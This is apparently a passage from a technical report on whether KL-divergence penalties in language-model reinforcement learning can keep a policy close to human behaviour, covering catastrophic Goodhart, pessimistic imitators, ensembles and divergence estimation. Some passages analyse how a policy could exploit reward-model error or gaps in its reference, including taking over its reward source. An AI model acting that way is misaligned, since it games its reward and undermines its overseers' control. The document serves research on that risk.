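A policy trained on a narrow reward can lose abilities the reward doesn't measure. The penalty discourages this by reducing the reward for outputs that the reference would rarely produce, which helps if the reference writes well and can do the tasks. A reference that solves equations better than most people is more useful here than one that makes the same mistakes as people, equally often. Machine-written training text does damage only if it makes the reference less capable or its outputs less varied.

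There is only weak evidence that the penalty is needed to preserve the base model's capabilities. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) calls it critical, but in the paper's own test with GRPO, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. The training was also on mathematics, so the test couldn't show whether the model had forgotten anything else.

Olmo 3 reports results on a wider range of tasks. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved on 13 of 17 benchmarks during reinforcement learning without a penalty, including tests of general knowledge and safety. The largest fall was 3 percentage points, on a mathematics competition. There was no matching run with a penalty, so nobody knows whether a penalty would have prevented the falls.

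Where forgetting does occur, other remedies may work better than the penalty. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that a larger penalty reduced forgetting only partly, and that averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a much better trade-off. GLM-4.5's developers targeted repetition, mixed languages and formatting mistakes. These faults appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the team collected prompts that were likely to trigger them and penalised the faults on those prompts.

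The penalty has a limited effect partly because reverse KL does little to stop a policy from dropping things the reference would write. *ARMOR* (2026) found that no penalty it tried made training both stable and productive, even with the best checkpoint so far as the reference, and attributes the failure to this weakness.

In theory, even a tiny penalty can preserve variety, because the optimal policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities for equally rewarded outputs, such as the correct solutions to a problem. In the theoretical model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a penalty collapses onto the correct strategies that were most likely at the start. The penalty can preserve several good strategies only if the reference already produces them, but they don't have to be strategies that people use.

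### Trusting people to avoid particular outcomes

Developers need a human reference when they want to infer from the fact that people don't do something that the policy won't do it either. If the base model gives that action even a little probability, the inference can fail, as it did for the odd reply.

A policy that matched people would sometimes commit fraud, write malware and lie to customers, because people do. Cohen and colleagues reply to this objection that the designers only have to trust people to avoid the particular outcomes the designers want to prevent. For example, office workers who inflate their expense claims could still be a good reference for an agent that must never take control of the system that provides its reward.

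The reply is sound, but it requires that people almost never bring about those outcomes. Suppose the designers want to guarantee that no policy within a divergence budget brings about some outcome more than 1% of the time. With a budget of 0.1 nats, people must bring it about less than once in six million times. With a budget of 10 nats, the human rate must be below one in 10⁴³⁶, so in practice people must never bring it about.

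It also matters why people have a clean record. A clerk who has never misused ten million customer files in one afternoon may be honest, or may have been unable to read them that fast. A policy that can read them that fast is in a situation no clerk has faced, so the clerk's record is poor evidence of what a person with that ability would do. People's past restraint is good evidence for the policy's situation only if the designers have seen people decline similar opportunities.

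### When even a perfect reference isn't enough

With some kinds of reward error, a policy can get a very high proxy score without being more useful than the reference it stays extremely close to. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

Suppose the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the reward's error. If U is heavy-tailed over the reference's outputs, then for any target score and any positive limit on the divergence, some policy has an average score above the target and stays within the limit. One way to construct such a policy is to raise the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score then rises by at least about c, because those outputs each score more than t. As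 t grows, they make up a smaller share of all outputs, and the divergence falls to zero.

For example, suppose the reference's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average score is then 1.5.

| Threshold | Reference's rate above it | Policy's rate above it | Rise in average score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
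| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by only about 0.02.

If the true value V is light-tailed, meaning that its extremes become rare at least exponentially fast, a near-zero divergence can't noticeably raise V's average, so the entire rise in score comes from the error X. The second policy in the table acts exactly like the reference in nearly every case, but once in 100,000 times it produces something with an enormous score that is mostly error.

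The theorem holds for any reference, including a perfect model of people. A human reference excludes outputs that people never produce, but the proof requires only outputs that they produce very rarely. The result implies that the policy is no more useful than the reference, but not that the policy is dangerous. Whether the policy's rare exploits do harm depends on what they are.

If the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average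 reward.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors tend to be actually worse, perhaps because the reward model responds to features that people dislike.

The proof shows that bad policies with high scores exist near the reference, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A bounded reward rules them out, so the result doesn't apply to a checker that awards only 0 or 1. But some goals have no natural bound. A trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed, and if its developers bound the reward, training penalises a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

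## Can a divergence budget be made to refer to people?

For developers who need the budget to refer to people, the obstacle is the log-ratio gap, the average of log(b/h) over the policy's outputs. They can try to measure the gap, or try to shrink it by changing the reference model or its training text.

### An imitator that understates probabilities

The gap can't be positive if the reference never makes an output more likely than people do, which is the earlier condition b ≤ M · h with M = 1. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that meets this condition with high probability. Like an ordinary Bayesian imitator, it gives a weight to each of many models of the demonstrator, the person or group it imitates. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models gives it, instead of averaging the models' predictions. When these models disagree, the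 lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

A parameter α controls how many models the imitator keeps. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

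In the earlier example of a team answering emails, the "steady" hypothesis is 1,000 times as likely as the "switch" hypothesis, under which the team sends only empty replies from 2030. If α is one in 10,000, the imitator keeps both hypotheses.

| First reply in 2030 | Steady | Switch | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1% | 100% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Anything else | 99% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
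| Ask the team | – | – | – | 99% |

The pessimistic imitator almost always asks. If the team then sends an ordinary reply, the switch hypothesis is ruled out, and the imitator follows the steady hypothesis from then on. Until then, each empty reply adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to a policy's divergence from the imitator, so a 10-nat budget allows only two of them. Measured against the ordinary imitator, a policy could send empty replies forever with a total divergence of 6.9 nats.

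The general guarantee has a short proof. If the true demonstrator h is one of the models that the imitator keeps, the lowest probability in the set can't exceed h's. So the imitator's probability ν is at most h for every output, log(π/ν) is at least log(π/h), and

D(π||ν) ≥ D(π||h).

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it never does anything that the demonstrator would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, an α of one in a hundred million makes that probability at least 99%. But developers don't know w, and the theory contains no general advice on estimating it.

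The guarantee also depends on what the imitator learns from. In the original design, the weights change only when the demonstrator acts. If the policy's own replies also counted as evidence, four empty replies would give the switch hypothesis 100,000 times the weight of the steady one, which would then drop out of the set. Further empty replies would add no divergence, so the policy could switch permanently with a total divergence of 18.4 nats. Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as a reference for reinforcement learning, but they define the weights over the whole history, including the policy's actions. Their guarantee assumes that the true model stays in the set, so it also needs the original updating rule.

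### What the caution costs

A policy may be unable to act within its budget. In the email example, an ordinary reply has infinite divergence from the imitator until the team has answered once. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act, ideally by asking a person. If unfinished episodes score zero, the policy still has a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

Even mild disagreement between models adds up over a long text. If the imitator's probabilities sum to S, any policy that always acts diverges from it by at least ln(1/S). If the models disagree just enough to leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the divergence over a thousand-token answer is at least 10 nats, even for a policy that writes exactly as people do.

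It is unclear how often the imitator would ask for help in practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried it on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match the mix they want. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. At one point, the model with nearly all the weight gave one combination of restaurant features a probability of 22%, but the models still under consideration gave it between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used 11%. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which had a client request, the imitator asked the agent for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

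The theorem guarantees much less. It bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. If the half-million models start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the toy problem. So the questions must eventually become rarer, but the theorem doesn't show that this happens within any realistic lifetime.

Nobody can run the imitator for language. Its models would be all computer programs of a certain kind. Restricting them to fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are still far too many. Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test, and they call how to approximate the imitator an open question. The guarantee also requires one of the models to be exactly right about the demonstrator, which they concede is often unrealistic. If every model assigns an output too high a probability, the lowest of those probabilities is also too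 high.

### Ensembles

The obvious approximation is to train an ensemble of base models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives each token. This helps where the models make different errors. Suppose people give an odd reply once in a billion times, while one model gives it once in ten thousand and another once in a million. The minimum then overstates the reply's probability by a factor of 1,000, compared with 100,000 for the first model alone, and the allowance ln M for that reply falls from 11.5 nats to 6.9.

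An ensemble doesn't help where its models make the same error, which is likely if they share a corpus and an architecture. Ten models trained on web pages with the same chatbot text would all learn to write like a chatbot. New random seeds wouldn't change that, and they might not produce even one model that gives the switch hypothesis significant probability. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data.

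A related idea has some practical support. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a 2019 system by Menda and colleagues that handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, and that proved more robust. But its tasks could be restarted after a failure, so the results are weak evidence about errors that have to be avoided the first time. An ensemble of language models would also multiply the compute needed for the reference by the number of models, and it would leave some probability unassigned at every token on which they disagree.

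### Cleaner training text

A developer could instead train the reference only on text from before 2023, or only on text of known human authorship. This removes the machine source from the corpus, so a policy that writes like a chatbot will diverge from the reference by more than a nat or two per document. A date limit does this more reliably than a detector, which probably left some AI text in MAI-Thinking-1's corpus. Either method may leave older machine text in the corpus unless the developer checks who wrote each document.

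A base model trained only on text from before a cutoff date still makes prediction errors. The imitator in the email example learned only from emails that people wrote, and a policy could still exploit it. Chinchilla predates ChatGPT, yet its estimated error is about 157 nats per thousand tokens. A date limit may even make errors in new situations more common, because it gives a policy more simple novelties that can trigger a switch.

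The developer also gives up recent text and the rephrased pages that raise benchmark scores. To avoid this, the developer could train the policy from a stronger model and use the clean one only as the reference, but the two models would then differ before reinforcement learning begins. If they differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over a thousand-token output is already 20 nats, which may be the whole budget.

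### A pinned early reference

Clean text doesn't prevent drift through fine-tuning and reference resets. A developer can detect that drift by pinning an early checkpoint, ideally the base model from before mid-training, and scoring the same outputs with both it and the working reference. In the earlier example of the odd reply with five rounds of resets, the policy is 0.5 nats from its current reference and 5.7 nats from the base model, which shows that the reference has moved. The policy is 13.6 nats from people, and the remaining 7.9 nats come from the base model's own error, which this comparison can't detect.

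This repair needs the fewest resources, only storage and some extra scoring. But publishing a figure doesn't restrain the policy during training, as a penalty for diverging from the pinned model would.

### Estimating the gap with a classifier

The gap depends on log(b/h), which a classifier can estimate without a formula for h. The developer collects equal numbers of texts from people and from the base model, then trains a network to tell them apart. For any text, the best possible classifier's odds that the model wrote it are exactly b/h. Averaging the logarithm of those odds over the policy's outputs would give the log-ratio gap.

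Trained classifiers approach this ideal only when the two distributions are fairly similar. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that the estimates are often badly wrong once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. At Chinchilla's estimated error rate, human text reaches that divergence from the base model after about 130 tokens. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows noticeably inaccurate estimates even for two simple bell-shaped distributions only 9 nats apart.

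This happens because a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still get the odds wrong. Suppose the true log-ratio for a text is 100 nats and the classifier estimates 10. It already gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%, so training does little to correct the estimate. More data helps very slowly. In a test with one parameter to fit, Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

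As a partial remedy, Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of datasets that changes gradually from one distribution to the other, train a classifier to estimate the density ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimates. This worked for divergences above 30 nats. However, each classifier is trained on one part of the chain and then applied to texts from elsewhere. They noticed this mismatch but didn't find it harmful in their experiments, whereas *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that it can make the final estimate significantly wrong.

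The mismatch is worse for a KL budget because the policy's outputs come from a third distribution. Odd replies would appear about 100 times in a million texts from the base model and almost certainly never in a million from people. Those counts support a ratio of perhaps 100, or 4.6 nats, when the true ratio is 100,000, or 11.5 nats. If the policy has learned something that both people and the base model hardly ever write, the classifier has no examples from either source and can only extrapolate, so it is least reliable on the outputs that matter most. If developers added the classifier's estimate to the penalty, the policy could also learn to exploit errors in it, as with any other proxy.

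### What a sample of human text can prove

A developer might settle for a lower bound on D(π||h), which could at least show that a policy is far from people. A common method uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any bounded function f that gives each text a score,

D(π||h) ≥ E_π[f] − ln E_h[exp(f)].

The inequality is tightest when f is log(π/h), plus any constant. Developers train a network to find an f that makes the right side large, which is why these are called variational bounds. They can estimate one average from samples of the policy and the other from samples from people.

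The second average is hard to estimate because a very rare text can dominate it. Suppose the policy gives a particular odd reply half the time, people give it once in a billion times, and f is F for that reply and 0 for everything else. With F = 20.7, the right side is 9.7 nats, which is the true divergence. But a sample of a million human replies almost certainly won't include the odd one, so the sample estimate of the second term is zero, and the apparent bound is F/2 however large F is. With F = 100, the developer would report 50 nats.

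A valid lower bound has to allow for texts that the sample happened to miss. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that this limits every method whose lower bound holds with high confidence whatever the human distribution is. With N human samples, such a method will almost never give a bound above ln N nats, even if the policy's probabilities are known exactly.

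The proof uses a second population in which a fraction 1/N of the texts comes from the policy and the rest from people. By the same mixture argument that applied to machine text in a corpus, the policy's divergence from this population is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from it contain nothing from the policy, so they can't be distinguished from samples from people. A method that often reported more than ln N for the real population would therefore overstate the divergence for the mixed one, and its bound wouldn't be valid. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version for the case where both distributions are known only through samples.

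A developer can therefore certify at most 13.8 nats with a million human texts and 20.7 with a billion. Certifying 157 nats would require about 10⁶⁸ texts. In the example with the odd reply, if a million human replies included no odd ones, the developer could establish a lower bound of about 5.7 nats with 95% confidence. The true value is 9.7 nats.

Lower bounds on D(π||h) can only be evidence against the human reading. To support that reading, a developer would have to show that D(π||h) is small, which samples alone can't do. As with M, if a sample lacks one of the policy's replies, people may never give that reply, in which case the divergence is infinite. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) states the general result that no test on a finite sample can distinguish a KL divergence of zero from one above a chosen threshold.

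The difficulty remains even when the divergence is finite. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) gives a family of examples with two outcomes. In one of them, a policy gives a reply half the time, and people give it either one time in 20 million or with probability e^(−10,000,000). A million human replies would look the same in both cases about 95% of the time, but the policy's divergence from people would be 7.7 nats in the first case and about 5 million nats in the second.

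Bu and colleagues show that D(π||h) can be estimated if, for some known f, no output is more than f times as likely under the policy as among people. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently reaches the same conclusion. But a developer who knew f would already know that D(π||h) is at most ln f. The number of human samples needed also grows, in the worst case, almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ replies of twenty tokens.

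Stronger assumptions can give a guarantee from a sample of realistic size. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) study how repeated paraphrasing can bring machine text closer to a person's writing. They assume that the person's distribution is a language model's distribution raised to some power and rescaled, with the same power for every prompt. Only that power then has to be estimated, and the error in the estimate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of human texts. They point out that training the language model on human text doesn't make the assumption true. For a base model, the assumption would rule out most of the errors that a developer wants to measure.

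McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and fitting models to the data instead. They estimate mutual information, a kind of KL divergence, as the difference between two models' prediction losses. In a test where the true value was 106.3 nats, their method gave 104.2, while six other methods gave between 4.9 and 62. To estimate D(π||h) similarly, a developer would fit a model to human text and use its probabilities in place of h. But a base model is already fitted largely to human text, so the result would be the ordinary KL penalty. The method worked in the test because each model scored the kind of data it was trained on, whereas a base model has to score the policy's outputs.

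### What a developer could report today

The loss on human text is much easier to measure. McAllester and Stratos show that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, provided that the loss has an upper limit. If no token can add more than 12 nats, a million human documents give the average loss per token to within 0.016 nats with 95% confidence, and usually much closer. The text's own unpredictability cancels when two models score the same documents:

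policy's loss − base model's loss = D(h||π) − D(h||b).

The difference measures how much worse the policy has become at predicting people. It detects human behaviour that the policy has dropped, which the usual penalty largely misses. Kang and colleagues made this kind of comparison by scoring human dialogue with matched base and assistant models. They also cite a study of simulated users in which training on a judge's scores made real human replies less likely under the model. The documents have to be new, because the models may have memorised older ones. The developer also has to know who wrote them, and as AI text spreads, that increasingly means paying people to write under supervision.

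None of the works above proposes the following list. It is an inference from their results and from the earlier evidence on drift.

| What to report | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's identity: checkpoint, training stages, corpus dates and any resets | Whose writing the budget could refer to | How well the reference predicts that writing |
| Total KL over a whole output or episode, with the prompts and lengths | How rare an event the policy could have made common | Changes made before the reference was fixed |
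| KL from the earliest checkpoint, on the same outputs | Drift through fine-tuning and resets | Errors the earliest checkpoint already had |
| Loss of the policy and the base model on held-out human text | Human behaviour that the policy has dropped | Outputs that people never produce |

In the example with resets, the loss on human replies would have risen by about 1.2 nats per reply, because the policy now gives ordinary replies only 31% of the time. Both that rise and the divergence from the base model would show that something had changed, but neither would show how far the policy was from human behaviour.
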